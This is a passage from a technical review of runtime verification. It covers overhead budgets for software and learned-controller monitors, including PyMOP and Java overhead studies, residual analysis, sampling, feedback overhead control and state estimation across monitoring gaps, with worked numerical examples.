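*RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) explains why boxing, which performs badly alone, is so useful in combination. Absorption loses little precision when the remaining generators are at right angles. In the hexagon example, absorbing (1, 1) into (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (2, 0) and (0, 2) and leaves the ranges of x and y unchanged, but absorbing (0, 1) into the slanted pair (1, 0) and (1, 1) doubles the range of x. New readings and repeated reductions gradually slant the generators, and an occasional boxing step restores the right angles.

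This suggests a simple rule for deciding what to do with each surplus generator g. Let v be the amounts of the remaining generators that add up to g, let G be the matrix of those remaining generators, and let ‖·‖ be the sum of the absolute values of a list of numbers. The monitor absorbs g if

‖|G||v|‖ − ‖g‖ < τ‖g‖,

and boxes it otherwise. The left side is the extra width that absorption would add, and τ is a threshold that engineers choose. For the slanted pair, the extra width is 3 − 1 = 2 and ‖g‖ is 1, so with τ = 0.1 the monitor boxes the generator. For the pair at right angles, the extra width is 2 − 2 = 0, so it absorbs the generator. The reduced set contains the original whatever the value of τ.

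The researchers tested the approach on 11 standard problems in reachability analysis, which the racing cars also used, with four size limits for each. In these problems the program can calculate the next step's equations in advance, so the main version of the rule uses them instead of τ. This version completed all 44 tests, whereas absorption alone completed 9 because its sets grew out of control in the others. In 82% of cases, the rule's set was at least as tight as the best fixed method's. The rule was also five times as fast as a one-step search and 100 times as fast as the longest search. A monitor usually lacks the next step's equations and would need the version with τ, which also did well on these problems at τ = 0.1. The paper includes no test on the robot arm, so it is still unclear whether the formula could replace the neural networks there.

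## Software monitored within an overhead budget

The robot arm produced ten readings a second, so its monitor could examine every one. But an ordinary program can generate millions of events a second, and a monitor that checks them all can make the program many times slower. Engineers limit this slowdown by removing checks, postponing them, skipping some events, or switching monitoring on and off. They developed most of these methods for general-purpose programs rather than learned controllers.

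### How slow a monitored program can become

In *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation*, Shen, Yaseen and colleagues (2025) present PyMOP, a tool that monitors Python programs while their tests run. They checked 1,463 open-source projects against 73 rules for using Python and its libraries correctly. One rule concerns a security hole. If a program checks its permission to use a file and then opens the file, an attacker can swap the file in between. Checking one file and opening another is harmless, so PyMOP has to track each file separately.

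The researchers compared four algorithms, which differ in how they find the right monitors for an event and when they create new ones. The table gives running times as multiples of the unmonitored time.

| How the algorithm works | Median | Mean | Maximum | Projects where it was fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches all combinations of objects seen so far | 9.08 | 33.96 | 5,500 | 5 |
| Keeps an index of related combinations | 6.61 | 17.15 | 879 | 141 |
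| Uses the index, but creates monitors only after a starting event | 6.60 | 16.70 | 880 | 295 |
| Also avoids monitors that could never reach a verdict | 5.78 | 12.33 | 849 | 996 |

A running time of 33.96 times the original is an overhead (M/R) of 3,296%. The medians are much lower than the means because a few projects had extreme overheads. Half of the test suites also took about a second or less without monitoring, so a few extra seconds were enough to produce a large multiple.

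The most elaborate of the four algorithms was fastest in 69% of the 1,437 projects that all four could complete, but its extra bookkeeping can be unnecessary for rules about a single object. In 849 projects, the four finished within two seconds of one another.

Java programs show similar overheads. In *An In-Depth Study of Runtime Verification Overheads during Software Testing*, Guan and Legunsen (2024) monitored 1,544 projects against 160 rules and found that running time rose to 23.6 times the original on average. In one project, tests that normally took 47 seconds ran for more than a day.

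### What drives the cost

If a program generates N events per second of its own running time, and the monitor needs c seconds for each, the overhead is roughly N × c, plus the time taken by instrumentation, the inserted code that reports the events. At 5 microseconds per event, the overhead is 50% for a program that generates 100,000 events a second and 0.01% for a controller that issues 20 commands a second. The figures for Python and Java therefore apply to monitors that follow individual function calls, not to a monitor that checks each command from a neural network. Some of the Python projects use machine-learning libraries, but the rules cover how a program calls the library, not what the trained model outputs.

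The time per event can grow with the number of monitored objects, because the monitor has to find the objects that each event concerns. PyMOP created an average of 3,845 monitors per project for 12,342 events, or about one for every three events. The flight monitors avoid this growth because their memory is fixed.

Guan and Legunsen found that instrumentation accounted for 60.5% of the time, although they had expected event handling to take most of it, as earlier research had assumed. Handling events and monitors took 15.5%, and waiting for locks between parallel threads took 9.3%. Event handling took the most time only in about the 5% of projects with the highest overhead. On these grounds, *Instrumentation Driven Evolution Aware Runtime Verification* (2025) criticises earlier methods of speeding up repeated test runs, and adds that they often lost the ability to find every new violation.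 A deployed system that runs for days is instrumented only once, at start-up, so the time per event matters more.

The number of events alone predicts the total added time poorly. Even without outliers, the correlation was only 0.44, compared with 0.53 for the number of monitors. In the project that ran for more than a day, a single rule accounted for that time, so it can help to measure each rule separately before trying to speed up the whole monitor.

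Guan and Legunsen also found that 99.87% of the monitors observed a sequence of events that another monitor had already observed at the same places in the program. These repetitions are useless for finding bugs, but a deployed system still has to monitor them because it must stop an unsafe command every time it occurs.

### Removing checks that a proof already covers

Static analysis examines a program's source code without running it. If it proves that part of a rule can never fail, the monitor needs to check only the rest, which researchers call the residual. The residual must give the same verdict as the original rule on every trace this program can produce, though the two may differ on other traces.

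Azzopardi, Colombo and Pace (2017) illustrate the idea in *Control-Flow Residual Analysis for Symbolic Automata* with a rule about data streams. In a simplified version of the rule, a program may write to a stream only while it is open, and reads must come in pairs with no write or close between them. A dash means the state does not change.

| State before analysis | open | close | write | read | look ahead |
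|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Open | – | Bad | – | – |
| Open | – | Closed | – | Half-read | – |
| Half-read | – | Bad | Bad | Open | – |

Suppose the source code contains no reads. The state "Half-read" is then unreachable, and looking ahead never changes the state, so the analysis can delete both columns and a row:

| State after analysis | open | close | write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Open | – | Bad |
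| Open | – | Closed | – |

The analysis can also remove instrumentation from the program. Suppose the program does three things in one run. It opens a log, looks ahead 1,000 times, writes 1,000 times, and closes it. It opens and closes 1,000 temporary streams without writing to them. Finally, it opens a results file, closes it if the user asks, and writes to it once.

| Analysis applied so far | Events reported if the user closes the results file |
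|---|---|
| None | 4,005 |
| Remove events that cannot matter to the rule | 3,005 |
| Remove streams that the program never writes to | 1,005 |
| Remove streams whose order of calls is provably safe | 3 |

The last three events are opening, closing and writing the results file. They depend on the user, so they can only be checked at run time.

Clara, an earlier tool for Java, performs such analyses on simple automata. Azzopardi and colleagues extended the approach to monitors with variables, where deleting an event that leaves the state unchanged can be a mistake. In one of their examples, a customer under suspicion must make three transfers before regaining full status. A transfer adds 1 to a counter without changing the monitor's state. If that event were deleted, the monitor would give the wrong result for a customer who had made all three transfers.

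In a payment system with 1,000 to 1,300 simulated users, full monitoring added 97% to the running time on average. Removing checks for absent events reduced this only to 96%, because those checks took almost no time. Ignoring a class of users who cannot make payments reduced it to 42%. Analysis of the order of calls then showed that the program never lets blacklisted users pay, so the monitor no longer had to calculate their risk, and the overhead fell to 4%. The researchers built this system themselves, and its code already enforced much of the rule, so the monitor would have more to check in a program with fewer checks of its own.

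The analysis takes a few seconds before deployment and loses no accuracy, but it relies on reading the possible order of calls from source code, where a neural network's decisions do not appear. Checks on the network's output would have to stay unless a tool such as NCubeV, which analysed the highway network, could prove them unnecessary.

### Checking later

A program can wait for its monitor or run ahead of it. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (Cassar, Francalanza and colleagues, 2017) compares the options using the rule that a user must log in before making a transaction. The strictest monitor pauses the whole program at every event, and a less strict one pauses only the component that produced the event. At the other extreme, an asynchronous monitor reads events from a queue while the program keeps running, so a user who never logged in may complete a transaction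 and take other actions before the monitor reaches that transaction.

Some designs compromise between these extremes. The program can queue logins but wait for a verdict at each transaction, because only a transaction can violate the rule. PolicyGuard checks language-model agents selectively in a similar way. Engineers can also set checkpoints where the program waits for the monitor to catch up.

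Queueing events postpones the checks without reducing the work. Suppose each check takes 2 ms, so the monitor can handle 500 events a second. If the program generates 1,000 events in one second, 500 are still waiting when that second ends, and the monitor checks the last one a second late. A car at 20 m/s travels 20 m in that time. In the condition for sufficient warning, W > Δ + C + R, the time in the queue counts towards C. If the program keeps generating more than 500 events a second, the queue and the delay grow without limit.

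### Skipping events

Sampling reduces the monitor's work. Bonakdarpour, Navabpour and Fischmeister, in *Time-triggered Runtime Verification*, object to invoking a monitor at every event because this causes high overhead and makes the program's behaviour unpredictable. A time-triggered monitor runs at set times instead, so engineers can plan for its load, but it may miss changes between samples.

Other systems sample events at random. By default, Amazon's tracing service X-Ray records the first request in each second and 5% of the others. The method in *Software Runtime Monitoring with Adaptive Sampling Rate to Collect Representative Samples* (Mertz and Nunes, 2023) lowers the sampling rate when the program slows down and keeps the mix of recorded requests close to the true mix. Compared with a rate that falls as traffic rises, it reduced the sampling error by 9 to 54% but had a 1 to 6% higher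 impact on performance. The method collects data and does not check rules. A safety monitor may also need a different sample, because a representative one contains very few rare events.

Suppose monitoring is on 20% of the time and a violation is too brief to last from an off period into an on period. The chance of missing a single violation is 80%. If the violation recurs ten times, the chance of missing all ten is

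0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about 11%. This assumes that whether the monitor is on at one occurrence is independent of whether it is on at the others, and that violations are no more likely when it is off. On average, the monitor detects the fifth occurrence, which may be acceptable for a slow memory leak but not for a collision.

The independence assumption fails easily. If the monitor runs for one second in every five and the violation recurs every five seconds, the monitor catches either all ten violations or none, so the chance of missing them all is still 80%. The same is true if all ten fall within a single on or off period. Rules that connect two events are even harder to monitor. If the events are far apart and the monitor observes each with an independent probability of 20%, it observes both only 4% of the time.

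### Holding the budget with feedback

When events are sampled at a fixed rate, the overhead still varies with the number of events. *Software Monitoring with Controllable Overhead*, by Huang, Seyster and colleagues, describes a feedback controller that switches monitoring on and off. The user sets a target overhead o, which the controller converts into monitoring's share of total running time, m = o/(1 + o). For a target of 10%, m is 1/11, or about 9.1%.

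The simpler version keeps two running totals, one for the time spent on monitoring and one for everything else. At each function call, it turns monitoring off if monitoring's share of the time so far exceeds m, and on otherwise. The program contains two copies of every function that needs monitoring, one with the monitoring code and one without, and the controller selects which to run.

The second version has a separate controller for each source of events. If an event arrives after a wait τ and takes a time p to process, the controller switches off monitoring of that source for

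d = p/m − (τ + p).

With p = 10 microseconds, τ = 5 microseconds and m = 1/11, d is 110 − 15 = 95 microseconds. The whole cycle takes 110 microseconds, and monitoring takes 10 of them, which is the permitted 1/11. If the next event arrives only after 200 microseconds, d is negative and monitoring stays on. Another controller periodically reassigns unused time from quiet sources to busier ones.

Huang and colleagues tested both versions on a file-compression program, where the monitor recorded the lowest and highest value of each integer variable. Monitoring everything added about 120% to the running time. With a 10% overhead target, the recorded ranges typically covered at least 90% of the true ranges. Skipping a value loses little in this task because successive values of a variable are often close together, but when a monitor checks a safety rule, the skipped value might be the only violation.

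The simple controller found no usable range for three variables that the program updated between 10 and 100 times, because those updates came during busy periods when monitoring was off. The separate controllers did better on such rare events but worse on variables with more than a million updates, because their calculations used up part of the budget. Engineers would need the separate controllers if the dangerous event is rare.

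The controller adds overhead even when monitoring is off. In an early version, reading the processor's clock at each decision added 23% by itself. The researchers instead had a separate thread update a stored time 100 times a second, which reduced the base overhead to 4%. With only ten updates a second, the controller underestimated its overhead and exceeded the target. Even with an accurate clock, the controller limits only the average overhead, so a system can stay within a 10% budget and still miss a deadline during a burst of events.

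### What a gap does to a verdict

Some verdicts remain valid despite a gap in the trace, because a single reading can show that a safety property was violated, whatever happened while monitoring was off. Verdicts that depend on the order of events are less reliable, because a missing event can cause a false alarm or a missed violation.

Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues (2011), in *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*, use a hidden Markov model of the program to calculate how likely each explanation of a gap is. They test this on software for a Mars rover, where every command to an instrument should succeed. In their example model, the rover loses 7% of dispatched commands and reports a result for the rest, of which 97% are successes and 3% are failures.

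Suppose a simplified version of the rule requires each command to succeed before the next one. The monitor observes a command and its dispatch, then a gap, then the next command. The gap is equally likely to contain one unobserved event or none.

| What happened | Calculation | Probability after dividing by the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden success | 0.5 × 0.93 × 0.97 = 0.451 | 90.2% |
| Hidden failure | 0.5 × 0.93 × 0.03 = 0.014 | 2.8% |
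| Nothing hidden, command lost | 0.5 × 0.07 = 0.035 | 7.0% |

State estimation puts the probability of a violation at only about 10%, whereas a monitor that ignored the gap would report a violation because it observed no success.

For longer traces, the algorithm keeps a probability for each pair of program state and monitor state. It updates these by forward filtering, as the landing monitor does, except that during a gap it sums over all the events that could have occurred, weighted by their probability in the model. In the rover study, this was much more accurate than treating the incomplete traces as complete. The estimate still depends on the model, which engineers learn from complete traces recorded beforehand, so it would not reflect a new kind of fault that occurs only during gaps.

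The calculation can also defeat its purpose by creating more gaps. Bartocci and Grosu (2013), in *Monitoring with uncertainty*, report that its overhead was often more than ten times that of monitoring the events themselves, which leaves less time for observation under a fixed budget. They describe two versions with lower overhead. One calculates the probabilities in advance and stores them in a table, which can become large and requires engineers to know the possible gap lengths beforehand. The other is a particle filter, which becomes more accurate but slower as particles are added. A quick look at part of the program's state at the end of a gap, which they call a "peek event", can rule out many explanations with little computation.

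### Spending the budget where the risk is highest

Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues (2012) combine state estimation with overhead control in *Adaptive Runtime Verification*. They applied the method to the Linux kernel, where code must lock a shared data structure before using it. Each data structure has its own monitor, which uses the estimated state to look up the expected number of steps before a violation. The controller gives more of the overhead budget to structures with fewer expected steps.

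To illustrate the possible gain, suppose a monitor can observe each of three data structures 20% of the time within its budget. In the next second, the first has an 8% chance of a brief violation, and each of the others has a 1% chance.

| Share of time observed | Chance that a violation occurs and the monitor observes it |
|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.2 × (8% + 1% + 1%) = 2.0% |
| 50%, 5%, 5% | 0.5 × 8% + 0.05 × (1% + 1%) = 4.1% |

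Dividing the budget unevenly catches about twice as many violations with the same overhead. But if the estimates are wrong and a violation occurs in a structure that is monitored less, the chance of missing it rises from 80% to 95%. The scheme also collects less evidence about structures estimated to be safe, so a wrong estimate may go uncorrected for a long time. Reserving a minimum share of the budget for every structure would limit both problems.

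The tables that reduce the overhead of computing the estimates add an error of their own. To keep a table finite, the method treats two sets of probabilities as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen amount ε in total. This approximation can add more than ε to the error when the algorithm rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, although Bartocci and colleagues argue that it cannot. Suppose two estimates agree that one state has a probability of 99% but assign the remaining 1% to different states. If the next event rules out the likely state, rescaling turns each 1% into 100%, and the two estimates now disagree completely. The stated error limit is therefore least reliable for unlikely events, which matter most to a safety monitor.

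A newer approach learns from experience which checks are worth making. *Faster Runtime Verification during Testing via Feedback-Guided Selective Monitoring* (Kim, Dutta and Legunsen, 2025) presents Valg, a tool that does this for Java tests using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The learned component is part of the monitor, which checks conventional software.

### Budgets for learned components

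The closest recent work with a learned component is the robot-arm monitor of Krsmanović and colleagues, which uses small neural networks to help save computing time. It still uses every reading, and its approximations never cause a missed alarm. Switching observation off is riskier because it can cause missed alarms.

State estimation could carry over more directly. Skurka and colleagues, citing Stoller and colleagues, already use hidden Markov models to monitor a landing aircraft, and switching off the camera for a step simply leaves that step without an observation. In the earlier example of a truck beside the runway, if the truck was waiting before the gap, the risk is 15% after one step without an observation, 17.5% after two, and then approaches 20%, whatever the truck is really doing. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 30% would therefore raise no alarm during the gap, however long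 it lasted. Engineers would have to lower the threshold while the camera is off, or limit the length of each gap and use the fallback controller if the camera does not return in time.
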